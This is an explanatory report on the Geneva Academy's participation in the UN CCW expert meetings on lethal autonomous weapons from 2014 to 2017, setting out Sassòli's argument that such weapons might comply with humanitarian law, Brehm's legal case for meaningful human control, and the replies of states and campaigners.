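# The Geneva Academy at the UN Expert Meetings on Lethal Autonomous Weapons

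## What were the expert meetings, and who from the Geneva Academy took part?

Between 2014 and 2016, governments met three times at the United Nations in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. UN documents call them "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS), and campaigners call them "killer robots". Governments had no power to negotiate at these meetings. Outside specialists in robotics, ethics, law and military operations opened the sessions. Two of them, the lawyers Marco Sassòli and Maya Brehm, appeared under the name of the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights, a Swiss university centre. When formal talks began in November 2017, the Academy and the Swiss foreign ministry held a panel alongside them.

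### From informal meetings to formal talks

The meetings took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons. Protocol IV banned blinding lasers in 1995, before they became operational, and delegates discussing autonomous weapons often returned to that precedent. By April 2016 the CCW had 123 parties, including all five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

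The CCW includes the major powers, but it works by consensus, so a decision passes only if no party objects. Mary Wareham (2014) pointed out in *Report on Activities* that one objection could have stopped the discussion of autonomous weapons before it started. Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a ban, so she wrote as an advocate, though her reports record the sessions speaker by speaker. In a second *Report on Activities*, Wareham (2016) recalled that after the CCW produced weak results or none on landmines in 1996 and cluster munitions in 2006, Canada and then Norway took the matter outside the convention, which led to other treaties.

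On 30 May 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, presented a report on autonomous weapons to the Human Rights Council. Several of the states that replied, including France, Pakistan, Switzerland and the United States, wanted the CCW to take up the subject. On 15 November the CCW's parties agreed to hold a four-day informal meeting of experts in May 2014.

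Under that first mandate, participants could only hold discussions. The chair wrote a non-binding report under his own responsibility. The mandate for 2015, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, reproduces, kept the same arrangement and allowed up to five days of meetings. The mandate for 2016 made the only substantive addition, which was to let the experts agree by consensus on recommendations for further work (UNODA, 2016).

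Ambassador Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel of France chaired the first meeting, on 13–16 May 2014. Ambassador Michael Biontino of Germany chaired the other two, on 13–17 April 2015 and 11–15 April 2016. Wareham put attendance at 87, 90 and 94 states, though her earlier report gives both 87 and 86 for the first meeting. The 94 states were 82 parties, one that had signed but not ratified, and 11 that had neither signed nor ratified.

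The 2016 meeting used its new power to recommend, cautiously, that states "may decide to establish" a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Biontino needed four drafts and three rounds of off-the-record consultations to get a text that nobody would block. China and Russia accepted it with reservations. China was not satisfied but could live with the text, and Russia thought more formal discussions premature. The CCW's Fifth Review Conference established the group in December 2016, and it first met on 13–17 November 2017, according to UNODA (2019).

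Any interested state may take part in the group, whether or not it belongs to the convention, and organisations attend as observers. The group's name is a little misleading because it suggests a small panel of independent specialists. The talks changed status in 2017. A GGE's key documents are officially translated, which matters to smaller delegations, and governments expect some concrete result from it.

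### How outsiders take part

People who do not represent a government can be heard in a few ways, most prominently by invitation from the chair. Each thematic session at the informal meetings opened with talks by invited speakers, and delegations then commented and asked questions. There were 18 invited speakers in 2014 (all men), 30 in 2015 and 34 in 2016.

These speakers generally spoke in a personal capacity. Wareham noted this of the 2014 panels on robotics and on military operations, and of Heyns, even though he held a UN mandate at the time. A speaker's affiliation in the programme therefore does not make the talk a statement by that institution, and this applies to the two speakers from the Academy as well. The case is less clear for staff of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), because the ICRC also delivers statements in its own name.

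Organisations can take part in other ways. The ICRC, UN bodies and registered non-governmental organisations attend the sessions and may speak, as nine campaign groups did in the opening debate of 2014. They also circulate papers and hold side events, which are panels that run alongside the official sessions and are not part of the official record. In May 2014 the British organisation Article 36 addressed a memorandum to the delegates, *Key areas for debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2014), on what the talks should cover.

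### The legal rules on the agenda

Much of the discussion concerned international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict. The CCW (2014) programme for the session at which Sassòli spoke listed five parts of IHL that recur in everything people from the Academy said and wrote on the subject.

Three are rules for carrying out an attack:

- **Distinction** means aiming only at military targets. Civilians have protection from direct attack unless, and only for as long as, they take a direct part in hostilities, as Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) summarises the rule. People who are wounded, defenceless or surrendering have protection too.
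- **Proportionality** forbids an attack when the civilian harm to be expected would be excessive compared with the military advantage.
- **Precautions** oblige the attacker to take constant care to spare civilians and to do everything feasible to check that a target is a lawful one.

The fourth applies long before any attack. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to check whether its use would break the law. This check is called an Article 36 review (the British organisation is also called Article 36). Each state conducts its own reviews, and at the 2016 meeting India observed that some states conduct none.

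The fifth, the Martens Clause, is the least precise. When no specific rule applies, it keeps people under the protection of the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. States and lawyers disagree about whether it can restrict a weapon on its own.

International human rights law, a separate body of law, protects individuals against the state at all times, including when police use force. It was on the agenda from the first meeting because a weapon built for war may later be used in law enforcement.

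### The Academy

The University of Geneva's law faculty and the Graduate Institute of International and Development Studies, also in Geneva, founded the Academy in 2007 and still share responsibility for its academic work. It teaches postgraduate students, publishes research and convenes meetings of experts. The Academy says it grew out of a university centre for humanitarian law that dated from 2002, had the support of the Swiss Confederation and the Canton of Geneva, and was meant to foster academic cooperation with the ICRC. The Academy added human rights law to the centre's focus on humanitarian law, a year after the UN set up its Human Rights Council in Geneva.

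The Swiss foreign ministry supported the creation of the Geneva Academy, according to the Academy's *Ten Years, Ten Milestones!* (2017). The two organised the 2017 side event together. Switzerland is also a party to the CCW with its own position, and at the 2016 meeting it put forward a working paper on approaching autonomous weapons through compliance with existing law.

### The record of participation

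The table covers the Academy's part in the CCW meetings, together with two expert meetings held outside them.

| Date | Occasion | Person | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 December 2013 | Expert meeting on armed drones and robots, Divonne, France | The Academy as an institution | Co-organiser, with the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) |
| 14 May 2014 | First CCW informal meeting, session on IHL | Marco Sassòli | Invited speaker |
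| June 2014 | Expert meeting on weapons reviews | The Academy as an institution | Expert meeting outside the CCW |
| 14 April 2015 | Second CCW informal meeting, session on the characteristics of LAWS | Maya Brehm | Invited speaker |
| 11–15 April 2016 | Third CCW informal meeting | Nobody among the 34 invited speakers | None as invited speaker |
| 13 November 2017 | Side event at the first GGE session | Maya Brehm | Panellist; the Academy co-organised the event with the Swiss foreign ministry |

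The Divonne meeting took place less than three weeks after the CCW had agreed to take up the subject. Wareham listed it first among six meetings that helped prepare for the first CCW meeting in May 2014. The other hosts included the US Naval War College, the London institute Chatham House and the ICRC. The Geneva Academy's *Armed Drones and Autonomous Weapon Systems under International Law* describes the longer research project to which the Divonne meeting belonged. Stuart Casey-Maslen, Milena Costas Trascasas and Nathalie Weizmann carried out the project, which produced a legal briefing in November 2014. The Academy had no publication of its own on the question until after the May meeting.

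Sassòli spoke on the second afternoon of the 2014 meeting, in a session that Mali's ambassador chaired. His subject was how autonomous weapons compare with other weapons under IHL. The records differ on his affiliation. The official programme and the list of speakers in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2014 CCW Meeting of Experts* (2014) give it as the Geneva Academy. Wareham lists him at the University of Geneva, which is also the affiliation given with his article from that year, *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2014).

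Both can be right, since the university is one of the Academy's two parent institutions. Sassòli did not run the Academy in May 2014, when Andrew Clapham and Paola Gaeta were its directors. He had been president of its board from 2007 to 2012 and was its director from 2018 to 2020.

Brehm attended the 2014 meeting as a consultant in the delegation of Article 36, whose director, Thomas Nash, spoke for it in the debate on IHL. A year later she was an invited speaker herself, and Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts* (2015) lists her under the Academy, first on a panel with speakers from a German research institute, the ICRC and the European University Institute. By November 2017 she had both affiliations, and the Geneva Academy's announcement of the side event, *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), describes her as a researcher at the Academy and an adviser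 to Article 36. One of the Academy's two speakers was therefore also working with an organisation that campaigned for a prohibition, though this does not discredit her legal analysis.

The side event took place over lunch on the opening day of the first GGE session. Nikolas Stürchler, who headed the humanitarian law section at the Swiss foreign ministry, moderated. Brehm shared the panel with Dustin Lewis of Harvard Law School. Each had a recent study to draw on, and the Academy had published hers that year.

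None of the 34 people in the 2016 programme (UNODA, 2016) is listed under the Academy's name, although the meeting spent a full day on IHL. Robin Geiss, who spoke that day about accountability, is listed as a professor at the University of Glasgow, and the University of Glasgow School of Law's *UN Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in Geneva* (2016) presents his talk in the same way. Nils Melzer, who gave two talks in 2014, is easy to mistake for an Academy speaker because he came from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a different institution in the same city.

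There is little evidence of the Academy's participation after 2017. A limited search for Academy side events at the GGE found only one, in November 2017, and no intervention or written submission by the Academy. The search did not cover every session from 2018 to 2026, so it may have missed some contributions. The five invited experts on one panel for which names are available, held on 27 August 2018, came from two American military institutions, University College London, the ICRC and an Indian technology company, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2018). The Academy continued to publish in the field. In 2024 it published a report on artificial intelligence in military decisions to use force and a research brief by Leif Monnett on the risks of autonomous weapons spreading.

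## Can an autonomous weapon obey the laws of war? The answer given in 2014

Sassòli's answer in May 2014 was a conditional yes. He thought an autonomous weapon might respect the law better than soldiers do, if engineers could one day build one that perceives the information it needs, applies IHL to that information and never does anything its makers did not want. Most of the objections he met and the problems he raised himself concern those conditions.

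He had made the argument seven weeks earlier at an ICRC expert meeting in Geneva. The meeting's report, the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), includes his own summary of the argument, which mostly agrees with Wareham's account of the CCW talk.

Some of the disagreement in 2014 came from people discussing different kinds of weapon. In his article of that year, Sassòli borrowed a definition under which an autonomous weapon can learn or adapt to changing circumstances. He wrote that no existing weapon could do what he was discussing, though one might within twenty years. The ICRC's meeting used a broader definition, which covered any weapon that selects and attacks targets independently. Armies already had such weapons, mostly in fixed positions and simple surroundings, and mostly for use against objects.

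### Sassòli's argument

Sassòli began by assuming that people can keep artificial intelligence under control, so that even a weapon that learns cannot do anything its makers did not want. He insisted on this because IHL addresses only human beings. A machine cannot have duties under it, and people can answer for a machine's conduct only if they can predict it, so he required that prediction always be possible.

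He also assumed, only as a possibility he could not exclude, that engineers might one day build a robot that tells lawful targets from unlawful ones as well as the average soldier does. He thought the main difficulty would be getting the machine to perceive the relevant facts.

Several authors and military manuals describe targeting decisions as partly subjective. Sassòli accepted that machines cannot make subjective value judgements, so no machine could comply with the law if it required them. But he suspected that the manuals were describing an unfortunate reality, and that the law itself requires an objective assessment of the facts in each case. He wanted states to agree on a formula for proportionality, with indicators of what to count and what to leave out, for human operators as well as machines. He admitted that manufacturers might be unable to model the endless variety of situations.

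If all this holds, the machine has several advantages over a soldier. Sassòli said that only human beings can be inhuman and only they can deliberately break rules they know. He thought it would be easier to get an engineer in a peaceful workplace to respect IHL than a soldier on a battlefield. A robot feels no hatred or fear and does not get tired. Soldiers often kill to save their own lives, but a robot can hold its fire until the last moment. It can also take in more information at once and process it faster. In the article, Sassòli wrote that his hopes came from experience, since he had come across many violations by human beings in real conflicts and none by robots, though he conceded that no robots had been there to commit any. His line "Robots do not rape", which drew an angry reply at the CCW, comes from Heyns's 2013 report to the Human Rights Council.

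The standard is the average soldier, so the machine need not be perfect. Sassòli allowed its strengths to offset its weaknesses, but he required a fresh assessment for every attack. A good record over a whole campaign would not justify sending the machine on a mission it would handle worse than a soldier. If it cannot carry out a particular attack lawfully, it must signal this and leave the attack to a human. Heyns, who also spoke at the ICRC meeting, expected the standard to be much higher in practice. He argued that the law already holds medical specialists to higher standards, and that people would be outraged when a machine killed civilians.

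Sassòli read the laws of war as not requiring a human to be present at the moment of attack. Important precautions apply to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and he thought these people could be far away and could have decided much earlier. They would have to set the parameters for the attack, make sure the robot kept to them and give it the information it needed to apply them.

Until there was revolutionary technical progress, he thought it wise to confine autonomous weapons to high-intensity conflicts against declared hostile forces, in situations that require no proportionality assessment. Even there, the weapon would have to recognise people who surrender or can no longer fight.

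### The problems he left open

Sassòli could imagine a machine estimating the danger to civilians. But the military advantage of an attack changes constantly with the commander's plans and the moves of both sides, and he argued that a weapon's own sensors cannot detect these changes. Somebody therefore has to keep updating the machine, unless the risk to civilians is absent or clearly negligible. He called this the most serious IHL argument against weapons that stay fully autonomous for considerable periods.

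The same problem affects distinction. Sassòli noted in the abstract of his article that a machine also needs current information on military advantage to determine whether something is a military objective. A bridge may be one while the enemy needs it for supplies and stop being one a week later.

According to Wareham, he told the CCW delegates that autonomous weapons would be better at evaluating military advantage. That is hard to reconcile with his written summary, and Wareham's short account may have left out the condition that humans keep the machine up to date.

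Sassòli also thought that whether a precaution is feasible depends on what the people using the machine can do. On that reading, an army could not excuse a failure to check a target by saying that its robot lacked the right sensor, if its people had another way to check. A robot might also allow some precautions that a soldier could not take. Because attackers must break off an attack once it becomes apparent that it is unlawful, he thought the weapon had to be as good as a human at perceiving changes around it.

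Sassòli found the liability of programmers a harder question, because they may finish their work years before a war and most of IHL applies only during armed conflict. He suggested that IHL should cover everything a state does with the aim of having effects in an armed conflict. Failing that, he argued, a state that goes to war with a weapon programmed to break the law has failed to take feasible precautions from the first day. In his summary, he said only that the issue of individuals' criminal liability is "trickier".

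### The replies in the room

Sassòli shared the panel with two other lawyers, and none of the three thought autonomous weapons inherently illegal. Nils Melzer called existing law "adequate" and suggested that governments develop guidance for Article 36 reviews. Matthew Waxman of Columbia University called a ban unnecessary and inappropriate, since autonomous weapons might reduce the mistakes that kill civilians. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014) argued against a ban at length in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published in the same journal volume as Sassòli's article, and gave one section to what they considered "misguided calls" for prohibition.

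Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch complained the next day that the panel left out legal experts who disagreed. In *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, she called for a new treaty banning the weapons in advance. Her complaint was fair, because participants at the ICRC's March meeting had argued both for relying on existing law and for an explicit ban, yet none of the invited IHL speakers in May argued for one. Belarus remarked that if existing rules were enough, no further discussion was needed, and one could just as well disband the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's negotiating forum in Geneva.

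Pakistan said that an autonomous weapon was "a killing machine" and no ordinary weapon in human hands, so that applying the same law to it was "highly debatable". Sassòli's argument partly answers this, because on his account the law applies to the people who build the machine and send it out, not to the machine itself. It is still unclear whether those people make the decisions that the law requires of them. Nash (2014), in *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 15 May 2014*, argued that IHL requires human commanders to judge the legality of individual attacks case by case. Sassòli thought that they could set the parameters beforehand. Better sensors will not settle this disagreement, because it is about what the law requires.

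Docherty said that the proportionality decision is made at the time of the attack, not when the commander deploys the robot. Sassòli partly agreed, and wanted constant updates for this reason. But the more often a human has to update the weapon, the less autonomous it is, and his argument for machines that act alone then applies only where there are hardly any civilians. Docherty also doubted that a robot could read tone of voice or body language, which soldiers rely on when fighters blend in with civilians. Sassòli expected it to be some time before anyone could use these weapons in counterinsurgency.

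His claim that targeting law is objective found little support among the critics. Sweden said that targeting requires subjective decisions which weapons would not be able to make in the near future, and that IHL effectively ruled out autonomous weapons for now. Two years later the anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued, in a briefing paper for the third CCW meeting, that military rules, unlike the rules in a computer program, always need interpretation in a particular situation. If she is right, a formula for proportionality would not remove the need for judgement, because somebody would still have to decide what its terms meant in each situation.

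France asked what "predictable" means, and how predictable autonomous weapons are. Predictability is a premise of Sassòli's argument, so the argument cannot be used to answer either question. He told the delegates that predictability was imperative but that every weapon can malfunction, so he evidently did not mean perfect predictability. Neither his summary nor Wareham's account gives a threshold.

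A talk on software at the ICRC's March meeting shows why the threshold matters. All safety-critical software in aircraft was deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same output. Many of the better techniques for classifying objects and planning actions were unpredictable, some even used random processes, and regulators had no way to certify them for tasks such as releasing weapons (ICRC). A robot would probably need those techniques to distinguish targets as well as a soldier. Sassòli's two technical assumptions are therefore in tension, since making robots better at distinguishing targets may reduce the predictability he required.

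Heather Roff went further, speaking for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that includes roboticists and philosophers. Sauer (2014) published her text in *ICRAC statement on legal issues to the 2014 UN CCW Expert Meeting*. She argued that commanders cannot have effective control over autonomous systems, because such systems are probabilistic by definition. This goes too far, since artillery shells also scatter, and armies use them lawfully because they know roughly how widely. Her stronger argument was that the doctrine of command responsibility covers a commander's human subordinates, not weapons. Sassòli can reply that the commander is answerable for her own decision to use the weapon, but then she must have been able to foresee what it would do.

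Roff also attacked the argument about rape, calling it "politically myopic and insensitive". Rape in war, she said, has often been an instrument of state policy. Sassòli's claim holds for crimes that soldiers commit out of fear, hatred or opportunity, but not for crimes that governments order. A machine that reliably does what its makers want would carry out an unlawful plan just as reliably, whereas a soldier might refuse.

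The ICRC observed that the panel's presentations rested on "many assumptions and unknowns". It asked whether "not inherently illegal" meant only that some lawful use was possible, and how anyone could test a weapon whose effects they could not predict. Sassòli could accept much of this because he had identified his assumptions as such.

The Martens Clause was a harder problem for Sassòli. Melzer had said that it was not a binding rule, and the United States denied that it prohibits any weapon. The ICRC replied that the International Court of Justice had found the clause an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in technology, and that it was part of customary law. Sassòli's argument does little to settle this dispute, because it shows at most that a machine might follow the rules on attacks. Someone who thinks it inhumane to let a machine kill even a lawful target could accept the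 whole argument and still object.

Other delegations were closer to his position. Germany pointed out that a weapon that is lawful in itself can still be used in ways that violate IHL, which fits his demand for an assessment of every attack. Israel proposed limiting a weapon to certain territory, targets or tasks, and programming it to wait for a human when the situation was unclear.

### Academy Briefing No. 8

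Weizmann, with Costas Trascasas, wrote the Academy's legal briefing of that November, *Autonomous Weapon Systems under International Law*, in a personal capacity and with Swiss support. The Academy describes it as a review of the legality of using these weapons. It covers weapons reviews, accountability, policing and the three rules on attacks. Its main conclusion on armed conflict is that lawful use is more plausible in static, uncluttered settings.

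An attack on tanks shows why the setting matters. Suppose a commander sends an autonomous weapon to find and destroy enemy tanks in open desert where no civilians live. Distinction requires the weapon to tell a tank from a truck and an enemy tank from a friendly one, which is fairly simple. It must also recognize when a crew climbs out and surrenders, which is considerably harder. Proportionality hardly comes up because there is no civilian harm to weigh, so the commander doesn't have to keep revising the value of each tank. As precautions, she can check the area beforehand, limit the weapon to a few hours and a fixed zone, and keep a way to call it off in case refugees appear.

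Now one of the tanks drives into a town and parks beside a block of flats. It is still a lawful target and the weapon may recognise it just as well, but the people around it could be soldiers or residents. The main issue is now proportionality. In the morning the tank blocks the road that the commander's troops need, and destroying it might justify some risk to the residents. By noon she has chosen another road. The attack would endanger the residents as much as before but bring much less advantage, so it may now be unlawful, even though the weapon's sensors would detect no change. The precautions are also more demanding. The commander has to consider using a smaller warhead, attacking at a different hour, or waiting until the tank leaves the town, and the weapon has to break off the attack if children come into the street.

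Sassòli's interim advice leads to almost the same result, allowing an autonomous weapon in the desert if it can recognise surrender, but not in the town. The briefing is more cautious about going further. Its conclusion depends on where the weapon is used and does not rely on the hope that machines will one day outperform soldiers. Sassòli treats the limits as provisional and gives reasons to expect autonomous weapons to improve respect for the law.

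If lawfulness depends on the setting, a weapons review has to assess the setting as well as the weapon. A state could approve the weapon in the example for open desert only. Some participants at the ICRC's March meeting doubted that anyone could hold armies to such limits, and the meeting found no standard methods for testing autonomous systems. At the CCW, India asked whether Article 36 reviews would be enough, because states had agreed on the rule when humans were central to the use of force. Docherty added that few states, if any, conduct their reviews transparently. Heyns wanted approval to come with conditions, such as limits on time and place and a licence for operators.

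The briefing also discusses the accountability gap that would arise if the weapon hit the block of flats anyway. According to the ICRC, states, commanders, manufacturers and programmers could all face liability under various bodies of law. War crimes are the difficult case because they require knowledge or intent. Heyns noted that the commander could say she had authority to use the weapon and relied on experts who understood it. Each programmer had usually written only one part of the software, perhaps for civilian use, and a state can be made to pay compensation but cannot be imprisoned. He granted that investigators might know more about the attack than they would about a soldier's, because the machine would record its every move, but they could still have nobody to convict. Heyns concluded that using autonomous weapons without clear accountability would be unlawful, so states should have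 a duty to ensure meaningful human control over each attack.

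## Must a human stay in control? The answer given from 2015 to 2017

Brehm argued that people must stay in control whenever a state uses force through an autonomous weapon, and that this control must be closer in policing than in combat. She supported "meaningful human control" at the CCW in April 2015, when several governments doubted that the phrase meant anything, and two years later she worked out a legal basis for it. Existing law supports much of her position, though probably not her demand that a person take part in every use of force outside combat.

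### The phrase and its critics

In *Key elements of meaningful human control*, Moyes (2016) credited his own organisation, Article 36, with coining the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Under this wording, controlling a campaign as a whole would not be enough. According to Article 36's *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW*, Brehm set out the organisation's approach at a lunchtime side event on 14 May 2014, the day Sassòli spoke.

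By the following April the idea had spread. Of the 32 states that spoke in the opening debate, Wareham counted 18 that expressed interest in it, and Austria submitted a working paper on it. The next afternoon Brehm spoke in favour of meaningful human control, in a session with Neil Davison of the ICRC and the researchers Marcel Dickow and Nehal Bhuta. The session also dealt with autonomy in a weapon's "critical functions", the selection and attack of targets. Wareham's report gives the delegations' replies but does not summarise the talks. Brehm explained the concept most fully in 2017.

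Many replies were sceptical. Switzerland called meaningful human control "an ethical not legal issue" and said that adjectives such as "meaningful" and "appropriate" had no meaning by themselves. France found the notion too vague and thought predictability might be a better approach. The Netherlands pointed out that many weapons reviews already look at predictability. India said its doubts had grown since 2014. Even Pakistan, which wanted a ban, was "equally confused". China warned against counting silent states as supporters. Poland was more receptive and asked whether the concept could be a starting point for national strategies.

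Britain described a practice close to what Brehm wanted to protect. Its delegation listed ten questions that its targeting staff ask when they validate a target, and said that the process rested on human judgement and that no machine envisaged for the future could do it. The next day it said that existing law was adequate for more automation, so it saw no need to make the practice a new rule.

Supporters of "meaningful human control" also wanted different things from the phrase. Article 36 (2015) told delegates that it was a way to structure debate about the problems, and certainly not a framework for developing fully autonomous weapons. In its *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed looking at how people control weapons today. Wareham explained that for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots,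 a duty to keep meaningful human control had the same result as a ban. Biontino, the chair, recorded in his draft report a widespread understanding that an acceptable weapon would require "some kind of human control", which delegates could accept without agreeing on how much control was needed or when.

### A legal meaning for control

Brehm (2017), in *Defending the Boundary*, gave the phrase a legal meaning. On this reading, the people who use an autonomous weapon must have the opportunity and capacity to assess whether they are complying with the law. They must also be able to take every step the law requires, including steps to prevent and remedy harm. This partly answers the French objection, because one can check whether anybody is still able to perform each duty that applies.

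The Academy published the study as its Briefing No. 9, with support from the Swiss foreign ministry. Brehm counted herself among the writers who doubt that autonomous weapons are inevitable and who see a preventive ban as a way to shape technology. She accepted that no rule of international law specifically prohibited or restricted autonomy in weapons, so her argument had to rest on general rules that states had written with other weapons, or with police officers, in mind.

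Like Sassòli, Brehm began from the premise that the law addresses human beings. This premise is not controversial, since the US military's law of war manual takes the same view. But Sassòli could imagine a machine applying IHL to the information it perceives, whereas Brehm thought a machine only calculates. In her view, applying a legal rule means interpreting it for particular facts, which a weapon cannot do however good its software is.

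Brehm also worried that once a machine selects the targets, its user can no longer foresee each target, or exactly when and where each shot will be fired. Such a machine works from a model of its surroundings, and it can behave unexpectedly when something changes that the model leaves out. She thought that machines that learn, and swarms whose behaviour emerges from many small interactions, would be even harder to predict.

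### The requirements and their legal basis

Brehm wanted people to keep enough control to work out in time which law governs the use of force, and to adapt the operation accordingly. This requirement follows fairly directly from existing law, since a state can hardly comply with rules it has not identified. She examined three unsettled questions: whether human rights treaties bind a state that uses force abroad, what starts an international armed conflict, and when an act of violence is linked closely enough to an existing conflict to count as part of it. The answers can depend on what people intended and controlled, which is hard to establish if a gun fired without anyone deciding that it should. The requirement does not oblige anyone to approve each shot. An officer could decide in the morning that peacetime rules apply and look again when the situation changes.

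For combat, Brehm required "active and constant" control over every individual attack, meaning continuous or at least frequent, periodic control. She also required the people in charge to limit each attack in space and time, so that they can recognise changed circumstances and adjust. Under this test, the permissible area and duration depend on how quickly circumstances can change.

One basis for this is the principle that a weapon's harmful effects must not escape its users' control in space or time. Brehm cited draft rules that the ICRC wrote in 1956 and the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. These offer modest support for frequent supervision, since governments never adopted the draft rules and the court did not find nuclear weapons unlawful in every circumstance. The duty to take precautions supports her position more strongly, because attackers who have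 stopped watching are unlikely to notice when they must call off an attack. Sassòli, however, would allow the weapon to do some of this monitoring.

Landmines are a difficult case for Brehm. A mine may lie unattended for months, and nobody checks who steps on it. A 1996 CCW protocol nevertheless permits mines if states record where they are, fence and mark the area, make the mines inoperable by technical means, and clear them after a set time. Brehm concluded from this that control need not be absolute, and that the proper limits can change, as they did when many states decided that these safeguards were inadequate and banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. But if the law already required frequent human control over every attack, those states would hardly have needed a new treaty. Her rule for combat is a reasonable proposal for taking precautions with a new kind of weapon, but it is harder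 to show that states have already agreed to it.

Outside combat, Brehm was much stricter and wanted people to be "continuously and actively (personally) engaged" in every use of force. In war, soldiers may attack a person because he belongs to a category, such as the enemy's armed forces, but human rights law generally requires the state to justify force against each person by what that person is doing. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, force must be absolutely necessary and strictly proportionate to a legitimate aim, such as defending someone from unlawful violence or making a lawful arrest. She concluded that human rights law leaves extremely little room for autonomous weapons.

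The European Court of Human Rights has also demanded that officials keep "the flow of events under their control", in *Mikayil Mammadov v. Azerbaijan* (2009), which Brehm cited. The case arose after a woman set herself on fire while officials were evicting her family. It supports a duty to manage an operation well, but has little bearing on who must decide on each shot. In a closer precedent, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights stated in a 2015 general comment that any machine autonomy in selecting human targets should be subject to meaningful human control. But a general comment is guidance on a regional treaty and does not bind the rest of the world.

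Heyns called it "an unspoken assumption" of human rights law that a human takes the decision to use lethal force. That is plausible, since the treaties' drafters were thinking of police officers. But even if everybody is owed an individual assessment, there is still the question of whether a machine might someday make it. Brehm's answer depends on her view that machines cannot make legal judgements. Without that view, her sources are good evidence against using today's machines but weaker evidence that a human must always be involved. Her requirement that a person be actively engaged every time a weapon fires also amounts to a ban in practice, because a weapon that meets it is no longer autonomous in the usual sense.

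Brehm's last requirement was that people remain involved enough when algorithms pick out targets to explain the reasoning behind a particular decision. She connected this with the rights to privacy, equal treatment and an effective remedy, because a system that sorts people using surveillance data can violate these rights before it fires at anyone. Human rights law obliges a state to account for a killing, but a court can often decide whether a shooting was justified from what the person was doing and what the officers knew, without learning how a program weighed its inputs. A general duty to explain the program would therefore extend the law.

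Other writers have argued for human involvement on different grounds. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) draws on proportionality and the Martens Clause, and accepts that existing law does not address the matter specifically. *Autonomous control is human control*, a post on the ICRC's blog, suggests treating a minimum level of human involvement as a requirement separate from control. The distinction is useful because a commander whose weapon does exactly what she set it to do arguably controls it even if she is asleep when it fires, so anyone who objects to that needs an argument about involvement. Shany's *Programmed to Obey* (2025) offers a normative argument of this kind, meant to hold even if the machines follow the rules on hostilities better than people do.

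Weizmann's 2014 briefing had dealt with policing more briefly, through the rules that force must be necessary, that capture is preferred to killing, and that the state must investigate deaths. A machine might satisfy these rules if it could recognise when an arrest was still possible and kept a full record. Brehm's requirement of personal engagement would still exclude it. She also looked beyond the right to life, to freedom of movement, liberty, privacy, discrimination and ill-treatment. Those rights matter even for a machine that never kills anyone but blocks people's way or fires rubber bullets.

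### An armed sentry at a border

Brehm built her study around sentry systems, which guard a line or an area. These systems already exist, and their supporters tend to present them as defensive and limited, and therefore acceptable. The Super aEgis II, made by the South Korean company DoDaam, can carry a heavy machine gun, and DoDaam advertises that it can detect a person three kilometres away by day. The original version could fire by itself. After customers raised concerns, DoDaam required a human operator to unlock the gun, though its engineers described this as temporary. Israel's Sentry Tech guns on the Gaza border also had a human operator, who pulled the trigger. In 2017, none of the sentries Brehm described was attacking people without direct human intervention.

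Suppose a state at peace with its neighbour puts such a gun on the border and turns the automatic firing back on. One night three people walk towards the fence, one of them carrying something long.

Somebody first has to establish which law applies. There is no armed conflict, so human rights law applies, and crossing a border without permission does not justify killing. The UN's 1990 principles on police firearms allow intentional lethal force only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life. The state must therefore assess separately whether each of the three is threatening someone. The long object might be a rifle or a walking stick. A rifle may justify force against the person holding it, but not against the other two.

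The gun can broadcast a warning, but the three may not understand the language, or may be too frightened to stop. A patrol could probably arrest them. According to Brehm, an officer must follow all this as it happens and personally decide whether to fire. If somebody is shot, the officer must get medical help and the state must investigate. The state must also be able to explain why the system marked that person as a target, beyond the fact that the sensor detected a human being inside the strip.

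The European Court of Human Rights has dealt with a cruder system of this kind, the mines and automatic-fire devices that East Germany placed along its border to stop people from fleeing. In *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001), the court found that Germany had not violated the convention by convicting three former East German leaders over deaths at the border, and it criticised the devices for their automatic and indiscriminate effect. A modern sentry could be more discriminating, and a government might rely on that difference, but it would not help if the government's policy was to shoot anyone who crossed.

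Suppose that war breaks out and the neighbour's army attacks across the same strip. Its soldiers are lawful targets under IHL because they belong to that army, so the gun may fire at them. Brehm would let the commander switch on automatic firing for one sector and a short period, provided the commander keeps watching or checks often and can stop the gun. The gun must still spare soldiers who surrender. In Article 36's 2019 paper *Targeting people*, Brehm also notes that the law forbids conducting hostilities on the basis that there will be no survivors, which is a serious problem for a gun set to shoot everything that moves.

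At dawn villagers start to flee through the same gap, and the commander has to turn off the automatic firing. A smuggler who crosses the following night would probably come under the policing rules again, although the war continues. The gun stays the same throughout, and a person has to notice each time the applicable law changes.

### Whether the CCW can deal with policing

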